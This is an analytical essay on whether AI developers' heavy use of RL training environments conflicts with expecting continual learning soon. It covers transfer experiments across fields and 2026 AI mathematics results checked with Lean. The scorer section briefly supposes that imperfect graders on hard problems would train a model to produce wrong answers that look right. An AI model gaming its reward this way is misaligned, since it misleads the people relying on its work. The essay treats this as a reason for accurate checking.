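In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was puzzled that some people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and were also enthusiastic about the growth of RL on prepared tasks. By AGI he meant something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, this spending on preparing them skill by skill was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not near.

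He thinks the tension is clearest in robotics. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. A program that learned as people do would solve much of the problem. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel also points out that before starting work, people don't practice with every piece of software they might need. They do prepare for a long time, though. Zvi gives the example of American doctors, who need a college degree, four years of medical school and then, by his count, four years of residency. He adds that many employees don't earn back their cost for years. So developers' preparation of their models doesn't prove that the models can't learn. The amount and detail of that preparation are better evidence, because medical schools don't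 train students to use each hospital's booking system.

The dilemma also leaves out gradual progress, which Patel himself expects. Later in the same essay, he predicts that some company will release a partial form of continual learning in 2026 and that human-level learning may take another five to ten years. During those years, models could learn some things on the job while developers still prepared them for others.

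### Teaching a skill once

A common reply to the dilemma is that even if every copy of a model could learn a skill on the job, it would be cheaper to teach the skill once, before release. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, makes much the same case for his business. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026) quotes a blog post in which he says people will teach an agent a task once so that it can do the task a million times.

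How many copies would justify the expense? Suppose, with invented figures, that an environment for some accounting program costs $1 million, and that an unprepared copy could learn the program on the job for $50, including computing, supervision and the cost of its mistakes. If E is the cost of the environment and c is the cost of learning on the job, preparation is cheaper when the number of deployments N satisfies

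N > E / c = 1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000

The $1 million is fairly close to what developers pay. A copy of a program for $20,000, plus 200 tasks at $1,000 each and $2,400 of computing per task, would cost $700,000.

The $50 figure is more of a guess, and it depends on sample efficiency. If a copy needed 400 corrections, each taking a dollar's worth of someone's time, learning on the job would cost $400 per copy, and preparation would be cheaper above 2,500 deployments. So a model that kept learning after release, but slowly, would still need a lot of preparation.

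The result would change much more if copies could share what they learn. One copy could then learn the program for $50 and pass the skill to the rest, and the environment would be a waste of money unless sharing was very expensive. (A later section looks at how copies might do this.) If copies shared only within their own firm, by reading the same notes, each firm would pay the $50 once. The developer would then need 20,000 firms to justify the environment, or two million copies at 100 per firm.

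The reply succeeds for very common tools. Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and terminals, which nearly every copy of a model will use. Even if a model learned efficiently, it would still be worth training it on these tools in advance if its copies couldn't share their skills. Heavy spending on such training is therefore weak evidence about whether developers expect continual learning soon.

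Developers train models to make PowerPoint slides, as consultants do, and Patel infers that they expect models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job. He is answering the claim that developers are using RL to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve continual learning. He argues that such a researcher wouldn't need to make slides. But developers also have products to sell in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to a filing reported by Tom's Hardware. A training environment that earns back its cost within a year is worth buying even if better learning makes it useless the year after. Spending on such environments shows that models can't yet learn these skills cheaply enough on the job, but it is weak evidence of what developers expect in three or four years.

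### Skills that belong to one workplace

Patel's main answer to the reply is that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to a company or situation. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work had included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher called this a textbook problem and said they could easily train a model to solve it. Patel agreed that this was possible, but objected that the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that the next small task would need another round of training. He thinks people are valuable partly because nobody has to set up new training for them for each small task.

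The same calculation supports him. If the laboratory uses five copies of a model and each can learn to recognise the cells for $50, learning on the job costs $250. Even a $20,000 training environment would need to serve 400 copies to break even. If the model can't learn on the job, a person will probably keep doing the task, because neither the laboratory nor the developer has a good reason to pay for the training.

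Cheaper environments would change this. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, suggested in a comment on the essay that a large group of AI agents could eventually notice which skills they lacked, build environments for them and train on those. If this brought the price of an environment down to $5,000, preparation would pay for itself at 100 copies, which a large company might well have. Kokotajlo thought such a group might acquire new skills faster than people do, even if it needed a thousand times as much data. But he accepted that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, because the copies couldn't each practise in a different real war.

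Broad training also cannot teach the assistant local skills, such as writing in the press officer's house style, in advance. If 10% of the tasks in a job depend on local knowledge, a frozen model that can do everything else will complete ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time, unless somebody puts that knowledge into its context window.

Nobody has measured this share across the economy, and Patel argues for it mainly from the variety of an ordinary working day. A notes file can easily hold a house style, but it may not be able to capture the biologist's skill at recognizing a macrophage. Mercor expects to sell more to individual businesses, and according to 茄子, it forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The forecast is for investors, but it would make sense if much of the remaining training and testing had to happen separately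 at each company.

### General workers and specialists

The coverage argument is strongest for a general worker with frozen weights, because its users will together bring it the whole range of work, including rare tasks. A specialist needs much less coverage. If a press office uses only 2,000 of the million task types, the developer can train on those and ignore the rest, even ones that are common elsewhere.

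Zvi thinks developers have barely explored specialist models. A company could put a very large computing budget into a model for one purpose without caring how it performs at anything else. A classifier could detect tasks outside the model's training and send them to a supervisor, just as junior staff are expected to refer unfamiliar work. In his reply to Patel's earlier essay, Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning and a little RL would probably solve the podcasting tasks Patel complained about, and that the obstacle was the lack of an easy product for this. A model that specialises in press releases would still benefit from broad pretraining, because a press release can be about almost anything, but it wouldn't need practice at preparing tax returns.

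Transfer would also reduce the breadth of training that a general worker needs. Suppose training on the 10,000 most common types also let a model do half of the remaining work. It could then do 84% of all work, as much as a model trained on 100,000 types with no transfer. If the model trained on 100,000 types had the same benefit, it could do 92% of the work and would complete ten tasks in a row 43% of the time, compared with 17% without transfer.

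Good in-context learning could help in the same way, and broad training may produce it. Kokotajlo suggested that enough varied RL environments might do for agency what pretraining did for common sense. Developers would then have a general agent that could enter an unfamiliar situation, work out what to do and keep notes in files. On this view, developers are training on Slack and Excel partly so that the model learns how to approach a program it has never seen, and they could stop adding environments once it did this reliably. If Byrnes's argument is right, such an agent could handle only tasks that need few deep new concepts. Most office software needs very few, since a person who knows one spreadsheet program can usually learn the basics of another in an afternoon.

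## What experiments show about broad and narrow training

Experiments on problems much simpler than office work give some support to Kokotajlo's idea that enough varied practice could produce a general ability to learn. In these experiments, variety changed the method the model used as well as increasing the number of tasks it could do.

### How variety produces in-context learning

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on tasks simple enough that the researchers could calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output

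y = w·x + noise

and after each one it predicts the output for the next input.

During training, w always came from a fixed set of M lists. There are two good ways to handle this. A model can memorise the M lists and work out which of them best fit the examples. Or it can ignore the set and estimate w from the examples alone with a standard formula called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

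Here X holds the inputs so far, y holds their outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose w is a single number and the training set contains only w = 1 and w = 3. A new task has w = 5, every input is 1, and the noise happens to be zero, so every output is 5. The memorising model settles on 3, the closer of the two training values, and never gets closer to 5. With σ² = 0.25, ridge regression predicts 4.0 after one example and 4.9 after 16.

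With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression, and it eventually performed close to the best possible level on lists that were not in its training data. The model trained on about 128 million sequences in every case, so the change came from the variety of tasks, not the amount of data.

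The researchers then varied the number of sequences per task separately from the number of tasks. Below about 16,000 tasks, more sequences per task made the model's predictions more like the memoriser's. Above about 33,000 tasks, more sequences made the model better at new tasks. The general method scored slightly worse on the training tasks than perfect memorisation would have. Larger networks needed more tasks before they switched to the general method, perhaps because they had more room to memorise.

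However, the new tasks all had the same structure as the old ones, and only the numbers changed. The experiment shows that a network can learn a procedure for learning, but it doesn't show that practice with expense forms would prepare a network for stock exchange forms. Office work could require many more or many fewer than 33,000 tasks.

More recent work trains language models to learn from what they read. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL in which a model studies textbooks and is rewarded for correct mathematical proofs. The training also improved results on tests of finding information and applying unfamiliar material outside mathematics. But even this kind of training can be too narrow, since every trained version did worse than the original model at carrying out a prescribed procedure. The paper suggests that this happened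 because training on proofs rewards valid derivations, while procedures require the model to follow detailed instructions faithfully.

### What practice in mathematics teaches

Experiments partly support the founder who told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer well to other abilities.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. The training method best predicted whether the gains carried over. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved in other fields too, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse.

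Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, and another learned through reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for correct answers. The RL copy's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 29.7 to 40.6, and its score for following instructions went from 69.2 to 70.0. The copy that imitated solutions fell to 21.9 on LiveCodeBench and 42.3 on following instructions.

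Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on mathematics from the same collection, and also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost after RL on mathematics:

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, 2026 test | Gemma, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
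| GPQA (science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Qwen still improved in programming and science, but by much less than in the earlier study, and it got worse on two other measures that had previously improved. Some of the difference may be because the new Qwen learned less mathematics. It scored 33.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 55.7% in the earlier study. Gemma's AIME score rose by only 2.5 points, so it had little improvement to transfer to other tasks.

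The planning result from 2025 is doubtful. It accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain that Huan and colleagues' model made in reasoning outside mathematics, mainly because their untrained model scored only 10.7. The same untrained model scored 54.3 in the 2026 test, so much of the original gain probably reflects how the researchers ran or marked the 2025 test.

In the newer experiments, adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on programming contests from 23.6 to 30.2. But its score on a test of using software tools, which had already fallen from 30.9 to 22.7 after mathematics training, fell further to 20.6. When asked for five facts about axolotls in that test, Qwen made the one required tool call before mathematics training. After the training, it made the same call but then simulated more of the interaction and repeated its calls,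 which counted as wrong.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results with a simplified model that first picks a strategy z and then carries it out. Training on questions x₁, x₂ and so on changes how often it picks each strategy on a new question x′:

π_new(z|x′) ∝ π_old(z|x′) × Πᵢ [π_new(z|xᵢ) / π_old(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

π is the probability of picking a strategy, and c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two questions overlap.

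Suppose a model is equally likely to reason at length or give a short answer, and training on one question raises the chance of long reasoning to 90%. On a new question with an overlap of 0.5, that chance rises from 50% to 75%. This helps if the new question is a hard science problem but hurts if the task is to make one tool call and stop. As in the two-weight model, the same overlap can cause both transfer and forgetting.

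The group also compared Qwen's answers before and after training, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers, though 16 answers can easily miss an approach that the original model rarely uses.

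Whether the trained model kept its lead with more attempts depended on the task. On the 2024 AIME, mathematics training raised the chance of success on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once and the trained model 83%, a difference of two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, which the untrained model rarely solved, the trained model did better on a single attempt (9.9% against 3.8%) and with 1,024 attempts (51% against 34%). So in competition mathematics, training mostly made the model more likely to use methods it already had. If that is typical, RL in one field can't replace broad pretraining, because the methods come from pretraining.

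### Fields that need their own practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared training on six fields under the same conditions. They took 3,000 examples each from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it) and questions about tables. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5 on each field and another on all 18,000 examples.

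Qwen readily improved at mathematics, programming and science through practice in other fields, but it improved substantially at logic, simulation and table questions only with direct practice. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's pretraining, which contained so much mathematics, code and science that practice in almost any field could bring those abilities out. They didn't vary the pretraining to test this. Difficulty may also be part of the reason, since practice in other fields raised scores more on easy mathematics and programming tests than on hard ones.

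The group then did larger training runs on 92,000 examples from all six fields. The 7-billion-weight model scored 39.4 on Zebra puzzles, which involve combining clues to fill in a grid. Three models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less. But training on all six fields didn't reliably improve results on other tests. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the broad model scored 35.8 and the best narrower model scored 39.6. On LiveBench, a general test, the 7-billion version was slightly behind the best narrower model, while the 32-billion version was well ahead, scoring 34.3 compared with 28.8.

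In the smaller experiment, the copy trained on all six fields generally matched or beat each specialised copy in that copy's own field. The broad copy was trained on the same 3,000 examples as the specialised one plus 15,000 from the other five fields, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. It does show that six fields can share one set of weights with little interference.

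Training on a narrower range of difficulty can also reduce transfer. When the group trained a model mainly on hard mathematics rather than a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming, was 73.1 instead of 82.3.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked at fields closer to office work. It compared 18 open models with their versions from before RL. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields the models had practised and fell by 3.19 points in others. The study also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in programming and one in subjects that depend more on knowledge. Training in mathematics improved programming, and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training in the knowledge-based subjects did help with mathematics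 and programming. Hu and colleagues think this is because the fields require different kinds of reasoning, since a proof or a program has strict rules, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document.

Several other experiments found that training on mathematics helps other fields more than training on those fields helps mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several answers. Practice with mathematics improved their choice of programs, but practice with programs did little for mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies instead of test scores, also found that mathematics transferred best. Practice in the other fields did nothing for mathematics or made it slightly worse. The size of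 the benefit is less certain, because *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports only marginal gains in programming and science from RL on mathematics, and worse performance on logic puzzles in larger models.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, offer a possible reason why training on mathematics can seem so effective. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. One copy was trained on mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on ordinary conversation, with scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer.

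| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Conversation practice improved MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics practice did, though mathematics practice kept a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. Both improved programming by about the same amount, even though the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Most of these gains must therefore come from something not specific to mathematics. The model already had much of the ability, and almost any good practice seems to have made it more reliable. The reward model may also have given higher scores to sound reasoning, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

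In conversation, however, the model trained on mathematics did far worse than the copy trained on conversation. Yin and colleagues found that conversational quality kept improving as they added prompts, while 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and programming. AlpacaEval uses another AI model to judge replies, so its scores reflect that model's biases as well as the quality of the replies. Even so, the results suggest that an AI assistant for a press officer should not be trained only on mathematics.

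These studies mostly used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and the largest had 32 billion. Frontier developers train much larger models on many more tasks, and transfer might be better there. On this evidence, training on mathematics or code can improve a model's performance on the other and on some kinds of science, but developers who want a model to handle puzzles, tables, tools or conversation well will probably need to train it on those too.

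### A model that stops at 1930

All of these models had already been trained on much of the modern web. Researchers need a model whose training data they know is limited to find out how far a model can go beyond its data.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also built a "modern twin", with the same design and the same amount of training computation, on text from the web. Talkie has read nothing about digital computers, apart from anything that slipped through the filters. (It does know a little about the Second World War and the United Nations, so some later text evidently did.)

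The researchers gave models of both kinds several example Python functions and a new programming problem from HumanEval, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than their counterparts, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

In one success, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus. Only one character changed, but the model had to recognise that decoding reverses encoding, which it could have learned from a pre-1931 book about ciphers, and apply that idea in a new notation.

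That result is consistent with Byrnes's view that text in the context window can't easily supply deep new concepts, but it is weak support because a few example functions are a poor introduction to programming. A person from 1930 would want a textbook and time with a computer. Researchers could run the test proposed for linear algebra on Talkie by putting a Python textbook in one copy's context window and training another copy on the same book.

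Talkie did worse than its twin on knowledge tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, skills that evidently don't depend on knowing modern facts.

Poor transcription may explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Two collections with the same number of tokens can therefore differ in their value for training.

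Talkie's training data is also narrow only in time. Its patents, law reports and etiquette manuals cover a wide range of subjects and ways of reasoning. The experiment tests a broadly trained model that lacks one modern field, so it doesn't show what a model trained only on law reports could learn.

### Could a continual learner start from less?

If a model could learn effectively after release, its developer might be able to leave out much of what models now learn beforehand. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed a small "cognitive core", a model that keeps the ability to reason but gives up most factual knowledge. A press officer's assistant built this way would have to look up who runs the company, but it could find the answer and use it.

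"Broad training" can mean training on many facts, many skills or a large amount of text, and a model can have one of these without the others. A model trained on an encyclopedia might learn many facts but few skills. Another might learn many skills with few facts, or be trained on an enormous amount of text that is all much alike. The proposal would reduce breadth of knowledge, and the experiments support cutting some kinds of breadth more than others.

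Adding more examples without more variety looks the least useful. In the regression experiments, more examples of too few tasks moved the model further toward memorising. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner, which another group had trained on 230,000 questions from many fields, 46 times as many as they used. General-Reasoner scored lower than their mathematics model on MATH500 (77.0 compared with 79.8) and a little higher on HumanEval (85.4 compared with 82.9). So a large increase in both the number and range of questions did little for mathematics and coding, though neither test measures what the extra questions taught about business or history.

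Some of the regression results are also consistent with a small core. A four-layer network, half as deep as the main one, switched to the general method at roughly 3,000 tasks, while the main network switched somewhere between 16,000 and 33,000. A model with less room to memorise may have to learn general procedures with fewer tasks. But both networks were tiny, and the general procedure for regression is a single formula. The procedures for understanding a contract or a laboratory slide may take up much more room.

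A core would also need to understand concepts to use the facts it looks up. It can quickly look up a chief executive's name, but a definition of "merger" won't help if it doesn't understand shares or boards. Concepts like these are partly knowledge and partly skill, because a reader uses them to make sense of everything else. Talkie could read normal English without knowing the history of the past 95 years, but it couldn't do much with Python. A developer could probably remove many names and dates with little loss of ability, but removing whole subjects is riskier.

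Some evidence also suggests that what a model learns early affects how easily it learns later. Lampinen's review found that pretraining gives some protection against forgetting, and the fields that improved most easily in the six-field experiment were probably the ones that appeared most in Qwen's pretraining data. A continual learner that started with very little pretraining might need many more corrections for each new skill and forget more of what it had already learned. None of these experiments tested that directly, because they either varied the training that came after pretraining or compared models trained on different collections of text without then teaching them the same task.

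Researchers could test this directly by training three models of the same size on the same number of tokens. The first model's data would cover many subjects and kinds of task. The second's would have the same tasks with most names and dates removed, and the third's would cover only a few subjects. Each model would then learn an unfamiliar job by updating its weights in response to the same corrections. The researchers would count how many corrections each model needed and check what it had forgotten. If the second model learned as quickly as the first, Karpathy's core would look practical. If the third did too, a continual learner could start from narrow data.

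Even if all three models could eventually learn the job through continual learning, a developer might pay for broad training to make later jobs cheaper to learn. Suppose, using invented figures, that a broadly trained model needs $50 of computing and supervision to learn a typical job and a narrowly trained one needs $400. If each copy had to learn separately, an extra $10 million spent on broad training would pay for itself after about 29,000 such jobs, a number that a popular assistant would reach quickly.

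## Why automated research may begin in coding and mathematics

A chemist gets better at research by doing it for years. A model whose weights are frozen at release can't learn this way, so a developer that wants it to do chemistry has to supply the practice beforehand. The model needs problems to attempt, a way to score the attempts, and enough examples of good work to get started. Practice in one field helps in only some others, so the developer has to find all three again for economics. Automated research should come early in fields where all three are easy to obtain.

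### What a scorer has to do

Mathematics has an unusually good scorer in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A program called a proof checker accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Justin Asher describes how research groups used the checker to produce practice material. They translated large numbers of problems into Lean, had a program search for proofs, and trained on the results, much as AlphaZero learned Go. Later groups taught language models to write Lean, so that a model could check each step as it went.

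Shortly before a model first reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao said nobody could hire enough people to grade long mathematical proofs for reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

A scorer's mistakes also do more damage as problems get harder. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the scorer passes. If it passes every right attempt, the share of rewarded attempts that deserve their reward is

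p / (p + f(1 − p))

If a scorer passes one wrong answer in a hundred, 99% of the rewarded attempts are right on problems the model solves half the time. That share falls to 50% on problems it solves one time in a hundred, and to 9% on problems it solves one time in a thousand. At that last rate, training would mostly teach the model to write wrong answers that look right. Models rarely solve research problems, so a field needs a more accurate scorer for research than for homework. A working proof checker passes almost no wrong proofs.

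Lean doesn't account for all the progress in mathematics. The model that OpenAI tested on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and the same reinforcement-learning system had produced the company's general-purpose agent. OpenAI did not publish how it scored the practice attempts. If it found a reliable way to grade written arguments, other fields may be closer to automation than the shortage of proof checkers suggests.

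Time is the other constraint. A training run might make 64,000 attempts in 100 rounds and update the weights after each round. If checking a round takes a minute, checking adds less than two hours to the run. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes a week and costs $500, the experiments cost $32 million, which a large AI company could pay. But the run takes almost two years, even if all the experiments in a round happen at the same time, because each round has to wait for the one before.

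### Five fields compared

The entries below are rough and describe typical work in each field.

| Field | Automatic checking | Time to feedback | Cost per attempt | Public data | Need for local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Good where tests exist | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | Very large | Moderate, high in private codebases |
| Mathematics | Nearly complete for proofs in Lean | Seconds to hours | Computing only | Large, though much less of it in Lean | Very low |
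| Machine-learning experiments | Good for scores, poor for what they mean | Hours to weeks | Tens of dollars to millions | Large, but companies keep much of their best work secret | Moderate |
| Wet-lab biology | Partial, from instruments | Days to months | Materials, equipment and labour | Large for sequences and structures, poor for failed experiments | High |
| Social science | Little | Weeks to years | Low for old data, high for new | Large, but few events can be repeated | High |

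Mathematical results are the easiest to check, and proving them requires the least local knowledge. A model that has read the literature doesn't need to know any organization's conventions to prove a theorem. Software has more practice material and more customers, but programs are usually checked with tests, which are less reliable than checking a proof. Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, so a program can pass them all and still fail on another input.

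Lean can narrow that gap. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark describes a project in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version passed the library's own tests, and the project then produced a proof that compressing and decompressing any file returns the original data. Much of the difficulty in commercial software, however, lies in questions that such a proof does not address, such as whether customers want the product.

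In machine learning, a program can score a new model on a benchmark, but a higher score can come from a better method, a lucky run or test questions that leaked into the training data. Finding out whether the result will hold for a model a hundred times larger takes another, much more expensive experiment.

Biology experiments also involve delays that programmers can't shorten, because cells take time to divide. Instruments record measurements automatically, but someone has to judge whether an odd reading is a discovery or the result of a badly prepared sample. Patel's biologist made this kind of judgment when she had to tell macrophages from lookalikes on her own laboratory's slides.

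Social science has plenty of data but few known answers to score a model's work against. An economist who asks whether a higher minimum wage reduced hiring in one city can't rerun the year without the increase. A developer could reward a model for papers that reviewers like, but honest, capable reviewers disagree about such questions, and f in the formula would be large.

### What developers can't do and what they haven't tried

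AI progress in a field can lag because models can't yet learn the field or because nobody has paid to teach them, and an outside observer can't tell which is the cause.

Companies have had their own reasons to favour mathematics. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that firms see combining machine learning's insight with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence. Mathematics also makes good publicity. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it put its frontier model and millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, only after it heard that Anthropic had solved at least one.

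In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi quotes the economist Kevin Bryan, who thinks a laboratory's first priority should now be to do the same for medicine, cancer and batteries. If the lag is mainly a matter of choice, spending money there should bring quick gains. If the lag comes from slow feedback and local knowledge, gains will come first in the parts of medicine that a computer can simulate or check, such as the shape of a protein, and more slowly in work that requires physical experiments.

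On a podcast with Schulman and O'Neill, Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge described what a real limit would look like. AI would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, and a gap between practice and reality would persist everywhere else. He thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation. But when asked why the world might not have changed radically by 2036, he cited this limit and a failure to solve continual learning.

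### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. The problems span number theory, geometry, logic and theoretical computer science. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some result on about 9% of them.

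The mathematical results were cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included, still less than many mathematicians earn in a month or two. OpenAI estimates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an earlier set of ten results from GPT-6 Astra needed about $2,000 of tokens in total. The model also wrote a Lean proof for each result.

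Lean proofs accompany fewer than half of the October results, though the counts differ:

| Count | Source |
|---|---|
| 42% of the main results | Leech and colleagues; Infobae, from OpenAI's repository |
| 127 of the solved problems | Hindustan Times |
| 162 of 722 manuscripts | Actu Alt Plus |

The figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) and an analysis by Leech and colleagues. They are more consistent than they look. Since 42% of 372 is 156, the first and last rows probably describe much the same work, and the middle row may leave out partial solutions. OpenAI has also been adding proofs to the repository.

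The errors found so far fit the idea that checking matters. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on it. According to Zvi, none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI repaired 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries that some of the majority without Lean proofs may contain serious mistakes.

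The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann Hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a sliver that narrows higher up the complex plane. The statement takes nine lines of Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. Human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). However, OpenAI says the result did not come from its usual procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it required far more than three hours of computing.

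OpenAI has not said which of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. A list might show whether the failures cluster in areas that need new concepts or are the harder problems in every area. Nobody outside the company can run the model. In comments in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can repeat them.

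### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem mathematicians care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October results matched the intended problems.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). A scorer would have been right to reward that attempt, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true might still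 be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

The strongest result so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers on it and certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. Human referees would have needed years to check a text of that length. By comparison, when OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced before the committee released anything.

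Alpöge's proof relied on both his judgement and Claude's ability. In a letter that appears in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes how he set the direction. He planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right analogous case, after which Claude "began to leave me in awe".

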